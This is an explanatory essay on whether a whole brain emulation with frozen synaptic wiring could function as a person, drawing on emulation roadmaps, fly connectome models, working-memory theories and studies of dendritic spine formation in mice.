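# Whether a brain emulation with frozen wiring could function as a person

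## What does it mean to freeze an emulation's wiring?

A whole brain emulation is a software model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. To make one, engineers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, use the scan to model its cells and their connections, and run the model on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the framework that the field still uses. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so any statement about what a human emulation could do is an inference. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons calls this the closest thing yet to a true human brain model, but explains that it ran at 1/120 of natural speed, covered about five minutes of biological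 time, and took its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell.

A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would contain the physical trace of the memory, or would report that there was none.

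Freezing an emulation's wiring means running its connections exactly as they were scanned, without simulating the constant rewiring that happens in a living brain. What a person would lose depends on which parts of a brain change with use, and how fast.

### The parts that change

A neuron, or nerve cell, takes in signals along branches called dendrites and sends signals out along a fibre called the axon. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron signals to another. Synaptic strength is the size of a signal's effect on the receiving neuron, which Sandberg and Bostrom measure by the voltage change that a given incoming signal produces there. Excitatory synapses push the receiving neuron towards firing, and inhibitory synapses hold it back. Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, small mushroom-shaped protrusions with a neck and a head, which researchers can watch through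 a microscope for days. "Wiring" means the full list of which neurons have synapses onto which others, and a complete map of it is called a connectome.

Use changes this machinery at very different speeds. Activity changes fastest, with neurons firing and falling silent within milliseconds. A synapse that carries many signals in a row may become weaker or stronger, because repeated use alters the chance that it releases its chemical messenger. This short-term synaptic plasticity fades within seconds or less, and it probably helps the brain process sounds and control movement. Long-term synaptic plasticity, a lasting change in the strength of an existing synapse, takes hold over minutes to hours.

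Structural plasticity is the formation and removal of synapses. *Rewiring of adult neural networks*, a review by Fauth, Lu and colleagues (2026), reports that it generally takes hours or days. The first precursors of new spines, however, can sprout within minutes of strong stimulation. Larger-scale growth is the slowest. Dendrites extend, retract and add new branch tips over months, and where the adult brain makes new neurons, they take more than a week to make a difference.

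The important distinction here is between changes in wiring, where a synapse appears or vanishes, and changes in strength, such as when an existing synapse grows larger. The two are easy to confuse because both alter the shape of the tissue and their technical names are similar. Fauth and colleagues warn that "structural plasticity" is different from "structural synaptic plasticity", which is the reshaping of a single existing synapse. The two processes also interact. The head of a spine swells as its synapse strengthens and shrinks as it weakens, and synapses on large spines survive longer. In a living brain, a synapse therefore often weakens before it disappears.

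### Three grades of freezing

In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system such as a brain by two equations:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x is the complete state of the system, I is its input, O is its output, and f is the rule that turns each state into the next. A simulation has to produce the same O, while an emulation has to use the same f, though it may label the states differently.

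The variable x lumps everything in the brain together. Freezing gets an exact meaning if we split x into parts according to what changes (activity, short-term synaptic changes, long-term synaptic strengths, wiring, and the set of neurons and branches). Freezing a part means replacing its rule of change with one that keeps it constant. If C is the wiring, a wiring-frozen emulation obeys C(t+1) = C(t) at every step, whatever the input, while activity and synaptic strengths keep changing by their normal rules.

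We can distinguish three levels of freezing, each of which fixes more of the emulation's state. The mildest stops only the growth of new neurons and branches, so synapses can still form and disappear between existing branches. A wiring-frozen emulation forms and removes no synapses, but its existing synapses can still change strength. Adding new neurons to it would have almost no effect, since a neuron without synapses has almost no way to influence the rest. A learning-frozen emulation also holds long-term synaptic strengths constant, so only neural activity and short-term synaptic changes continue.

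| What changes | Usual timescale | No new neurons or branches | Wiring-frozen | Learning-frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural activity | Milliseconds | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Short-term synaptic plasticity | Up to seconds | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Long-term synaptic plasticity | Minutes onward | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Formation and removal of synapses | Hours to days | Continues | Stops | Stops |
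| Growth of branches and new neurons | Weeks to months | Stops | Stops | Stops |

By the strict standard, no frozen model is an emulation, because part of f is missing. But Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that any model could meet it, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. They suggest a softer test, which a model passes if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Its behaviour is then practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

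A frozen model could pass that softer test for a while. A brain's wiring hardly changes in one second, so freezing it introduces almost no error over that time, but over a year the error could be large. The practical question is how long the emulation can run before the error makes it fail.

An emulation with frozen wiring can still, in effect, delete a connection by weakening it to nothing. Fauth and colleagues report that many modellers have ignored structural plasticity on the grounds that removing a synapse produces, to a first approximation, the same network as setting its strength to zero. But the emulation cannot create new connections, so two neurons without a synapse between them at the time of the scan will never have one, however often they fire together, and can influence each other only through intermediaries.

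The builders might try to get around this by filling the model in advance with zero-strength synapses wherever an axon passes close enough to a dendrite, then letting ordinary strengthening turn some of them into working connections. That would amount to rewiring, and it would greatly enlarge the model. The model would also differ from a real brain. Fauth and colleagues point out that synapses use energy and that a brain cannot maintain every possible connection. They add that an absent synapse and a silent one are equivalent at a single moment, but not necessarily over time.

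Besides its role in learning, rewiring tends to bring neural activity back towards its usual level. Neurons that lose their normal input, for example after damage to the retina, grow extra spines that partly make up for the loss, while epileptic seizures reduce the number of spines. Fauth and colleagues call this homeostatic structural plasticity, though they also cite experiments in which long silencing made neurons lose spines instead. An emulation with frozen wiring would have to keep its activity in balance by other means. However, it would avoid the synapse turnover that continues in a living brain even when experimenters block neural activity.

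### New neurons and remodelling in the Roadmap

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom considered whether an emulation would need growth at all. The evidence they had suggested that adult brains produce new neurons mainly in a few separate regions, and not to any great extent in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The process is also slow compared with neural activity and ordinary plasticity. They concluded that an emulation could probably ignore new neurons if it had to function faithfully for only a few days and did not have to show truly long-term adaptation or consolidation, the process by which a new memory becomes durable.

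They did not make the same allowance for synapses, noting that spines in the adult brain can change within hours to days, although most stay in place for months. They thought the remodelling of dendrites and synapses probably matters for learning and adaptation, even in an adult emulation without new neurons. Their argument supports the mildest grade of freezing for a run of a few days. It counts against frozen wiring in any emulation that has to keep learning, but they gave no estimate of how soon the effects would appear.

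Their summary table gives informal estimates of how likely various complications are to be necessary. Unlike their text, it groups neurogenesis (the birth of new neurons) with remodelling, although the two have quite different consequences for a short run. It rates the pair "somewhat likely" to be needed and of medium difficulty, because they call for models of cell mechanics and growth. Short-term synaptic plasticity, which all three grades of freezing retain, is rated "very likely" to be needed. It poses only minor problems and adds one to three extra variables per synapse.

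### What "function as a person" could mean

The Roadmap also defines success levels, which help separate requirements that the phrase "function as a person" combines. The lowest levels are only preparations: a list of the brain's parts (1a), a complete scan (1b), and a database that combines them (2). At level 3, the model produces basic activity of the right kind, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness. Level 4 requires the full range of behaviour typical of the species and a full capacity to learn. At level 5, the model resembles one particular brain more than any other and retains most of that brain's memories and skills.

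Freezing is more of an obstacle to meeting level 4 than level 5. A learning-frozen emulation fails level 4 outright, and a wiring-frozen emulation fails it if any normal human learning depends on new connections. Level 5, as worded, concerns memories and skills already present at the time of the scan, and freezing preserves these to the extent that they lie in the wiring and in synaptic strengths. So although Sandberg and Bostrom present the levels as a hierarchy, a frozen emulation might be recognisably a certain individual and yet lack a capacity that every healthy human has.

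Above these come three levels that each capture a different sense of functioning as a person:

- **6a, a social role.** The emulation can fill some role and others accept it there. It might, for instance, perform all the tasks of a normally human job. In the limiting case, people who knew the original could not tell from its responses that they were dealing with an emulation.
- **6b, a mind.** The emulation has subjective experiences of the same kind as the original brain would have had.
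- **6c, personal identity.** The emulation is a continuation of the original person, either as numerically the same person or as a surviving successor, so that the original would have had reason to care about its future as their own.

How much learning level 6a requires depends on the role. Translating a single letter requires remembering things for an hour or so, whereas a family doctor has to remember patients for years. If the emulation had no memory of the previous day's conversation with a friend, the friend would know at once that something was wrong.

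The definitions of levels 6b and 6c do not mention learning. Whether they presuppose it is a philosophical question, which Sandberg and Bostrom chose not to examine because they regarded levels 6a, 6b and 6c as poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. They said it is not obvious how the three levels relate to one another, or how far success at levels 4 and 5 would produce them. An emulation's failure at level 4 therefore does not settle whether it could hold a job, have experiences or be the same person as before, and each of these questions needs its own argument.

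### Where the 2025 report places plasticity

Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on several separate scales, two of which bear on freezing. Their plasticity scale has four steps. At the first, the network and its synaptic parameters are completely static. The second has limited plasticity, such as short-term plasticity only. The third has more extensive plasticity, such as a rule that changes a synapse's strength according to the relative timing of the signals on its two sides. The fourth has full dynamic plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections.

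The grades of freezing match this scale fairly well. A learning-frozen emulation is on the second step and a wiring-frozen emulation is on the third. An emulation that lacks only new neurons and branches is near the top. The bottom step is more severe than any freezing discussed here, because it removes even short-term changes.

Their other scale is the learning horizon, the span over which a model can learn: not at all, for seconds, for days, or for years. Plasticity describes the inside of a model, whereas the learning horizon describes its observable behaviour. They do not say how the steps of the two scales correspond. The ends seem easy to match. A model with only short-term plasticity should be able to learn for seconds, and one with all the brain's forms of plasticity should be able to learn for years. It is much harder to say what horizon an emulation with frozen wiring would reach.

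On its website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "minimal brain emulation" for the least a model needs to count as an emulation rather than a simulation. The model must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, include a diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons (neurons simulated as single units, without branches), and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. Plasticity is not on the list, so even a model with learning frozen could qualify.

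The website and the full report are different editions. The website sets the minimum for a "whole brain" at 95% of the neurons, and the full report sets it at 90%, so a list from one edition does not prove what the other requires. Meeting the minimum only qualifies a model for the term. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured by comparing a model's predictions with a biological reference.

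Schons, who co-wrote the report, asks for more in his essay, arguing that any viable emulation must include changes in the wiring due to activity. He acknowledges that no official list of necessary components exists, and adds that no existing model has all the components he names. The summary for general readers, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), also includes how connections change over time in its definition of brain emulation models.

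These statements can both be true, because the website gives the conditions for entry and Schons describes the goal. A model with frozen wiring could then be a legitimate emulation of a brain as it was on the day of the scan, while becoming a steadily worse match for how that brain would have developed.

### Reasons to freeze

Even if rewiring is part of the goal, the best reason to leave it out is that nobody can yet predict exactly where and when a synapse will form, stabilise or disappear. Fauth and colleagues say that modellers currently have to treat these events as random, with various factors raising or lowering the odds. The many factors include the size and age of the spine, what its neighbours within a few micrometres are doing, whether mitochondria lie nearby, and the state of the surrounding support cells. Much of the evidence comes from animals and from cells in a dish, so it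 is uncertain how far it applies to people.

A connectome records the wiring at a single moment. Imaging over hours or days shows synapses forming and disappearing, but only in parts of a network. A scan could therefore supply an emulation's starting connections but not the rules for changing them. If builders guessed at those rules, they might give a person connections that the original brain would never have made, and the errors would accumulate the longer the emulation ran. Freezing the wiring would also be inaccurate, but that error would be easier to understand and correct later.

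A second argument for freezing is that rewiring is hard to simulate, but software can already do it in simplified form. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that rewiring would need little extra computing compared with simulating neural activity. They thought building the model would be the involved part, because a program that stores only a list of connections and their strengths has no record of where each branch runs, and simulating growth requires modeling the geometry and mechanics of every piece of dendrite. Fauth and colleagues hold that large models will be feasible to run only if researchers first reduce the molecular and cellular details to a few effective rules. They also mention that one such set of rules, based on neurons regulating their own activity, has already been adapted for large-scale simulation. The main obstacle is not knowing the right rules, which leads back to the first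 argument.

The remaining reason for freezing is to keep copies alike. Someone who ran many copies of one emulation, perhaps for short tasks, might want this so that they could learn about the others by testing one. Freezing the wiring would help only partly, because wiring-frozen copies would keep the same connections but their synaptic strengths would drift apart as soon as their experiences differed. Learning-frozen copies would keep the same strengths too. They still would not behave identically from moment to moment, since they would receive different inputs, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise and chaos alone to make emulations of the same brain diverge. But they would differ only in their current activity and short-term synaptic changes, and an operator could erase both by returning each copy to the same saved state.

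## What could a frozen emulation do in its first minutes?

The strictest case is a learning-frozen emulation, which keeps only neural activity and short-term synaptic changes. Suppose one starts running in a simulated room and somebody says good morning. It could probably recognise the greeting, answer it and say where it grew up. It is harder to predict whether it could then follow an unfamiliar argument, because neuroscientists disagree about how a brain keeps things in mind for a few seconds.

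### Abilities already stored in the connections

Recognising a face, understanding a sentence and playing a well-practised piano piece all depend on synapses shaped by earlier learning, but they do not require those synapses to change further. An emulation of a French speaker should therefore still speak French, and an emulation of a pianist should still be able to play the piece if it has working hands. Emulations should also be able to recall old memories. On a widely held view, a cue such as a wedding photograph activates some of the neurons that were active at the wedding, and these activate the rest through strong connections. Neuroscientists call this pattern completion.

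The emulation would start without a train of thought, however. Zanichelli and colleagues describe synaptic mapping as a destructive process that begins after death, with chemical fixation of the brain. A scan of fixed tissue records structure but not the neural firing that was under way, so whatever the person was thinking about at the end would be lost. Starting up might be a little like waking from a deep anaesthetic, remembering one's past but not the last moment.

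Reasoning draws on the same stored abilities, but it also requires working memory. To multiply 17 by 6 in your head, you might recall that 10 times 6 is 60, hold on to the 60 while you recall that 7 times 6 is 42, and then add the two. The recall should be safe under freezing, but the emulation would also have to hold on to the 60 for a couple of seconds.

### What fixed connections do in models of the fly

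The best evidence that fixed connections can support perception and action comes from the fruit fly, whose brain researchers have mapped synapse by synapse. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,400 neurons of the adult fly brain. Every neuron followed the same rule. Incoming signals pushed its voltage up or down, the voltage leaked back towards rest, and the neuron fired if the voltage crossed a threshold. The researchers took the relative strength of each connection from the connectome and used each neuron's predicted chemical messenger to determine whether it excited or inhibited its targets. The only number they had left to choose was the size of a single synapse's effect. The model's connections never change, even briefly, so it is more rigid than a learning-frozen emulation.

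When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, as it does in a hungry fly. The motor neuron responded in every run with the true connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs after they shuffled those strengths. The model also identified the known members of a separate circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae.

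Some of its predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that a poorly understood class of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, except when the sugar was strong, and experiments on live flies confirmed both predictions. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiment. That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because many of the tests came from a screen in which most cell types had no effect on the proboscis. Without the screen, the figure is 84%.

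Vision is a harder test, because detecting motion means comparing what the eye receives now with what it received a moment ago, so the network must keep some trace of the past. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the fly's motion pathways with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome does not show how strong a single synapse of each type is, or how quickly each type of cell responds. The researchers found values for these 734 unknowns by training the network to judge motion in video clips. Once trained, the network keeps its trace of the recent past only in its voltages. Although the training used no recordings of neural activity, the network's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types where the answer was known,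 the set of trained models correctly predicted whether the cell responds more strongly to brightening or dimming.

When the researchers also tried keeping the wiring but choosing the unknown values at random, the network still did well on brightening and dimming but poorly on the direction of motion. A frozen emulation's synapses must therefore be set to the right strengths from the start, because it could never correct a value that its builders had misread from the scan.

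These models leave out many processes found in real brains. Shiu and colleagues list gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between neurons), the animal's internal state, long-range chemical signals and all activity at rest. These gaps probably explain some of the model's errors. For example, it cannot show how one inhibitory neuron releases a circuit by silencing another, because at rest there is no activity to silence. They also cite work on the worm *C. elegans* showing that wiring alone predicts the spread of activity poorly. Builders of a human emulation could add the missing processes without allowing learning at any synapse, so the omissions are not evidence against freezing itself. The more relevant limitation is that both models were tested only on immediate reactions, not on remembering something for ten seconds.

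Newer maps will allow tests of more behaviours. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because their map contained the whole circuit, while many other behaviours depend on neurons that run down into the nerve cord. Zanichelli and colleagues list a 2025 connectome of a male fly that covers both the brain and the nerve cord.

### How a brain might hold a thought

According to the older account of working memory, neurons hold information by continuing to fire. A stimulus sets off a particular pattern of activity, and the neurons in that pattern excite one another strongly enough to sustain it after the stimulus has gone. Much of the evidence comes from tasks in which an animal sees a cue, waits, and then responds. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fire selectively during the wait. *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity* reports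 that the animal responds incorrectly if something interrupts this firing or the wait is too long.

Doubts arose when researchers looked at single trials. Averaging over many trials can make sparse, irregular firing look steady. *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity* reports that most neurons fire only sparsely during the wait, although a few seem to fire persistently. Fiebig and Lansner (2017), in *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation*, cite an experiment with an 18-second wait in which the relevant cells fired fewer than two extra spikes per second. They also cite evidence that a memory can survive pauses in the firing, which counts against the view that interrupting the firing destroys the memory.

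Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks (2008), in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory*, proposed that synapses carry the information through the quiet periods. Each spike lets calcium into the sending end of the synapse, which makes the next release of its chemical messenger more likely. This is short-term facilitation. Let u be the probability of release and U its resting value. With each spike, u changes as follows:

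u → u + U(1 − u)

So each spike moves u a fraction U of the remaining distance to 1. Between spikes, u drifts back towards U with a time constant of about 1.5 seconds. After t seconds without a spike, its excess over U has shrunk to e^(−t/1.5) of its initial value.

If U = 0.2 and four spikes arrive so quickly that we can ignore the decay between them, u rises from 0.2 to 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and finally 0.67, an excess of 0.47. After three seconds the decay factor is e^(−2), or about 0.135, so the excess has fallen to about 0.06 and little of the trace remains.

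Another variable in the model from *The synaptic correlates of serial position effects in sequential working memory* is the amount of chemical messenger remaining. Spikes use it up, so the synapse is almost empty right after the burst. The supply recovers within a fraction of a second, but u falls more slowly. One second after the burst, u is still about 0.44, and a signal through the synapse has roughly twice its resting effect.

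The neurons that represent the remembered item are then quiet but primed. A weak input to the whole network will make them fire before the others, and their burst raises u again. The memory can therefore persist if a burst refreshes it every second or so. Deliberate rehearsal, which the amnesic patient H.M. relied on, may help sustain these bursts.

Mongillo and Tsodyks have since added augmentation, a slower form of short-term strengthening that lasts for ten seconds or more. It builds up each time an item is reactivated, so items held in memory longer have stronger synapses, and the network can use this difference to recover the order in which they arrived. The commentary *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory* calls this theory conceptual, because it does not rest on particular neural recordings, but says it could be tested experimentally. Disrupting augmentation should impair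 memory for order and timing but not for the items themselves.

Sustained firing, facilitation and augmentation would all still occur in an emulation whose learning is frozen. If working memory consists of some mixture of these, the emulation could do the multiplication and carry on a conversation.

### The case that thinking itself needs fast learning

Fiebig and Lansner argue that facilitation is severely limited because it cannot store a new association. It happens on the sending side of the synapse, so it strengthens all of an active neuron's outgoing synapses, wherever they lead. This can keep a familiar item available, such as the word "piano", but it cannot link two groups of neurons that don't already have suitable connections. Sustained firing has a similar problem. Neurons for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" could all stay active at once without recording which colour belongs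 to which shape, unless the brain marks the pairs some other way, such as by the timing of their spikes.

Fiebig and Lansner's alternative is fast Hebbian plasticity, in which a synapse changes according to whether the neurons on both sides of it are active together. They tested the idea in a simulated patch of cortex with 5,760 excitatory and 384 inhibitory neurons. The network began with no stored items. They showed it 12 patterns of activity, each for one second, as a stand-in for a list of 12 words, then let it run without cues to see which patterns came back. Between five and eight did, mostly from the beginning and end of the list, which is also where people tend to recall more words. Patterns from the middle came back only 20–30% of the time without a cue, but about 80% of the time when they gave the network half of the pattern.

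The model has a setting that scales how readily synapses learn, and setting it to zero freezes the network. Fiebig and Lansner left learning on throughout. If the setting were zero from the start, the list would presumably leave no usable trace, because the model stores the patterns only in changed synapses.

A strict freeze that spares only changes lasting seconds would remove the biological process, which lasts too long to count as a short-term change. In the simulation, the trace fades with a time constant of five seconds, but in the experiments that Fiebig and Lansner cite, the strengthening that followed a brief burst had a fast component with a time constant of about 1.6 minutes and a slower one of about 19 minutes. In another experiment, the strengthening lasted six hours at synapses that carried few or no signals.

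If they are right, freezing would damage thought at once. An emulation told that the key is in the blue teapot would understand the sentence, because every word is familiar, but it might lose the link between key and teapot as soon as its attention moved elsewhere. *An Indexing Theory for Working Memory Based on Fast Hebbian Plasticity* (Fiebig, Herman and Lansner, 2020) extends the idea with a model in which the prefrontal cortex builds a temporary index to long-term memories held in other areas. Cueing one memory then brings up another that was recently paired with it. On this theory, a frozen emulation would keep all its old memories but have great trouble connecting any two of them in a new way.

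A simulation that matches human recall shows that fast Hebbian plasticity could support such recall, but not that brains depend on it. Fiebig and Lansner say that facilitation and other mechanisms may well operate alongside it. We guess that an emulation without this plasticity would still retain familiar material well but would lose new combinations. Cautious builders could avoid that risk by exempting this one process from the freeze, since its effects fade on their own. But copies with different experiences would then have different synapses for minutes or even hours.

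### Adapting through activity alone

An emulation with fixed synapses can still change its behaviour in response to what happens to it. Its activity depends on what it has recently sensed and done, and its next action depends on that activity.

A toy example shows how. Someone is choosing between two slot machines, and the activity a of one neuron follows the rule

new a = 0.9a + 0.1r

where r is +1 if the latest result favoured the left machine and −1 if it favoured the right. The player picks the left machine whenever a is above zero. Starting from zero, five results in favour of the left bring a to 0.41. If the luck then turns, four results in favour of the right push a below zero, and the player switches. The player has adapted twice, yet the values 0.9 and 0.1, which stand for synaptic strengths, never changed.

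In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues showed that a network can acquire a strategy like this through training. They trained a recurrent network, whose units feed signals back to each other, on many related choice problems. At each step it received its previous choice and the resulting reward as inputs. They then fixed the connection strengths and gave it new problems of the same kind. The network tried the options and came to favour the better one, using only its activity. They proposed that, similarly, slow synaptic learning driven by the chemical messenger dopamine tunes the human prefrontal cortex until its activity amounts to a fast learning system of its own.

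A human emulation would inherit a prefrontal cortex with decades of such training. It might therefore pick up the house rules of a card game, or notice that the person it is talking to dislikes being interrupted, and behave accordingly for a while.

However, this kind of fast adaptation works only for problems that resemble the ones in training, so it would not give a monolingual emulation a second language. The lesson also lasts only as long as the activity that holds it. The toy player's record of any one result shrinks by a tenth with each new result, and a distraction could erase it. The artificial units that Wang and colleagues used were also designed to retain information over long stretches. Emulated neurons would have to rely on ordinary working memory, so if Fiebig and Lansner are right about how that works, fast adaptation would suffer too.

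### What would fail early

The first obvious failures would probably be in movement. People who put on prism glasses that shift their view sideways miss when they reach for a cup. After a few dozen attempts they reach accurately again, and when they take the glasses off they miss in the opposite direction. This after-effect suggests that the brain has changed how it turns sight into movement, a change most researchers attribute largely to the cerebellum. A frozen emulation with the same shift in its view could deliberately aim to one side of the cup, but the correction would never become automatic.

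Living in a simulated body could be like wearing those glasses permanently. A person's skills are adapted to the length of their arms and the strength of their hands. Any mismatch in the simulation would cause errors that practice could not remove, so the pianist might hit the wrong keys despite knowing every note.

Habituation, the fading of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence, would suffer as well. Some of it would survive, because busy synapses run low on their chemical messenger and neurons respond less after sustained firing. But both effects wear off within seconds or so. A person who moves into a room with a loud clock barely notices it after a week, whereas the emulation would notice it afresh whenever the ticking resumed after a pause.

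The spinal cord poses the most serious problem. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that its neurons learn, and that the circuits for standing and stepping are too flexible to be hardwired. If builders scanned only the brain, they would lose the control that the person had built up in the cord. They could attach a generic model of a cord and let it adapt, but Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that this might take as long as rehabilitation after an injury. The simulated body would be essentially paralysed for months of subjective time. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that this would threaten personal identity, since people with spinal injuries remain who they were, but they think it would make the emulation much less useful.

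That estimate assumes an emulation that can learn. If learning were frozen in both brain and cord, the body would still be paralysed after those months. Even so, the emulation might be able to talk, because the nerve cells that drive the tongue, face and voice box sit mainly in the brainstem, which a brain scan would include. Breathing also needs the spinal cord, so the simulator would have to supply the air.

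The simplest solution would be to scan the person's own spinal cord. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it has 13.5 million neurons, few enough that scanning and simulating them would add almost nothing to the total work. They note that the retina and the nerve clusters that regulate the organs might raise similar problems. Alternatively, the builders could let the emulation learn to control its body well before freezing it, but the frozen person would then have months of extra memories, many of them of being paralysed. The builders could also adjust the software that turns motor signals into movement until each command had its intended effect.

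For a very short run, the builders might be able to leave out most of the body. Sandberg and Bostrom think a basic emulation needs bodily senses and movement only to the extent that they keep the brain working in the short term. They consider a body important over longer periods, citing evidence that sensory or motor deprivation causes intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days. If some of these problems arise because synapses adjust to the missing input, freezing might protect against them, but nobody knows whether they arise that way.

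## How soon do new memories and skills need new connections?

A wiring-frozen emulation would avoid most of the early problems of a learning-frozen one, because its existing synapses can still change strength. It could presumably get used to a ticking clock, correct its aim after putting on prism glasses, and remember which teapot holds the key. It is uncertain how long these gains would last in a brain that cannot add synapses.

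Nearly all the direct evidence comes from mice and rats, because seeing a synapse appear requires aiming a microscope at living brain tissue. Much of this evidence shows only that new synapses appear after learning, not that the memory depends on them. The rewiring could, for example, bring neural activity back to its usual level after learning has disturbed it. To find out whether memory needs the new synapses, researchers have to prevent or destroy them and then test the animal, which is much harder.

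### Changes at existing synapses

Some lasting changes take only seconds. The hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events, contains neurons called place cells. Each fires when the animal is at a particular spot. In *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields* (2017), Bittner, Milstein and colleagues recorded from hippocampal neurons in mice running on a treadmill. A single long electrical surge in a neuron could make it fire on later laps at the spot where the surge occurred, because inputs active within a few seconds before or after the surge grew stronger. A new synapse could hardly have formed that quickly, so the neuron must have used connections it already had. An emulation with frozen wiring could also strengthen its existing connections, which gives it at least one plausible way to store a one-time event.

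Synapses often change strength by adding or removing receptors, the proteins on the receiving side that detect the chemical messenger. Aziz, Wang and colleagues, in *Distinct kinetics of synaptic structural plasticity, memory formation, and memory decay*, trained mice on a movement task that depends on the cerebellum, either in one block or in sessions separated by rests. Just after training, both groups had learned about equally well and had lost similar amounts of the AMPA receptor, the main receptor for fast excitatory signals, from the synapses involved.

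*Optogenetic Control of Synaptic AMPA Receptor Endocytosis Reveals Roles of LTD* (2018) describes a light-controlled protein that stops active synapses from withdrawing their AMPA receptors. Using it in mice interfered with motor learning. Early learning, at least in the cerebellum, therefore seems to need changes in synaptic strength, which an emulation with frozen wiring could still make.

Of the two groups of mice that Aziz and colleagues trained, the one given spaced training lost about half of the synapses and spines within four hours, and its memory lasted. This rewiring removed synapses, which an emulation with frozen wiring could imitate by weakening them to zero. Skills that a brain learns by pruning may therefore survive freezing better than skills it learns by adding connections.

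### What happens without new proteins

For a long time, researchers who wanted to disrupt memory storage mostly used drugs that stop cells from making new proteins for several hours. Davis and Squire reviewed these experiments in *Protein Synthesis and Memory* (1984). Typically, drugged animals learned the task about as well as others and still remembered it minutes or hours later, but they did badly when tested after that. For the rest of the morning, a mouse might avoid the compartment where it had received a shock, then walk into it the next day. Early memory seems to use proteins that are already present, while lasting memory needs new ones.

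The drugged mouse is a poor stand-in for an emulation with frozen wiring. Lasting changes in the strength of existing synapses also need new proteins, as Fauth and colleagues note, so the drug blocks those changes as well as new connections. An emulation would keep the changes in strength, so it might remember the shock the next day when the mouse does not. The drug also blocks new connections less completely than frozen wiring would, because it wears off and may not stop spines that sprout within minutes from material already in the cell. It deprives neurons of proteins they need for other functions, so some of the forgetting may be a side effect. A living synapse may also decay without new proteins, whereas a simulated synapse keeps its strength until a rule changes it.

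Well-practised skills seem to be less vulnerable to these drugs. *Gradual consolidation of skilled sequential movements in primary motor cortex* reports that blocking protein synthesis in this area, which controls voluntary movement, had less effect on monkeys' performance of memorised movement sequences after long training. The researchers suggest that each practice session may make the memory unstable before it is stored again. If so, an emulated pianist could conceivably damage the memory of an old piece by practising it. But this would happen only if storing the memory again required new synapses, and mice that return to an old skill do not seem to grow extra ones.

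### New spines within an hour

Engert and Bonhoeffer (1999), in *Dendritic spine changes associated with hippocampal long-term synaptic plasticity*, confined strong stimulation to a short stretch of dendrite in hippocampal slices kept in a dish. New spines grew there when the synapses were lastingly strengthened. Almost none grew elsewhere on the same dendrite, or in slices where the researchers had blocked the strengthening. The growth took only minutes, and Fauth and colleagues report that boutons, the swellings from which axons release their chemical messenger, can form about as fast.

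In *Rapid formation and selective stabilization of synapses for enduring motor memories*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2009) found that new dendritic spines can form nearly as quickly during ordinary learning as in experiments with a dish and an electrode. They taught one-month-old mice to reach for a single seed. Some of the animals' cortical neurons contained a fluorescent protein, so the researchers could photograph the same stretches of dendrite repeatedly. The mice in the first-day comparison had made 30 reaches and succeeded in more than 10. Within an hour of that session, new spines in the part of the motor cortex that controls the reaching paw amounted to 10.6% of the number of spines seen the day before, compared with 4.7% in untrained mice.

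The earlier photograph was a day old, so the images alone do not show that the spines appeared during that hour. That inference rests on a comparison with untrained mice, which the researchers handled in the same way and photographed over the same period.

Other comparisons also link the spines to learning. Mice that reached for a seed too far away to grasp grew no extra spines, so exercise alone did not cause the growth. The few mice that trained for days without learning to grasp the seed also grew no extra spines. Among the learners, the number of successful reaches on the first day accounted for about 77% of the variation in spine growth. This correlation does not show whether the growth caused the success, the success caused the growth, or strong activity in the motor cortex caused both.

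A spine in a photograph may not be a working synapse. Xu and colleagues think theirs probably worked, because experiments in brain slices had found that new spines respond to glutamate, the main excitatory messenger, just as mature spines of similar size do. Electron microscopes can show the synapses themselves, though not in a living animal. *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning*, a review, cites synapse counts made this way in rats that had trained to reach for food pellets. The rats had more synapses per neuron in the motor cortex by day 7.

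### Which new spines last

Most new spines soon disappear, but practice makes them more likely to last. Xu and colleagues counted how many of the spines formed in the first four days remained.

| Day | Remaining in trained mice | Remaining in untrained mice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.1% | 43.8% |
| 8 | 55.3% | 25.8% |
| 16 | 51.0% | 19.2% |
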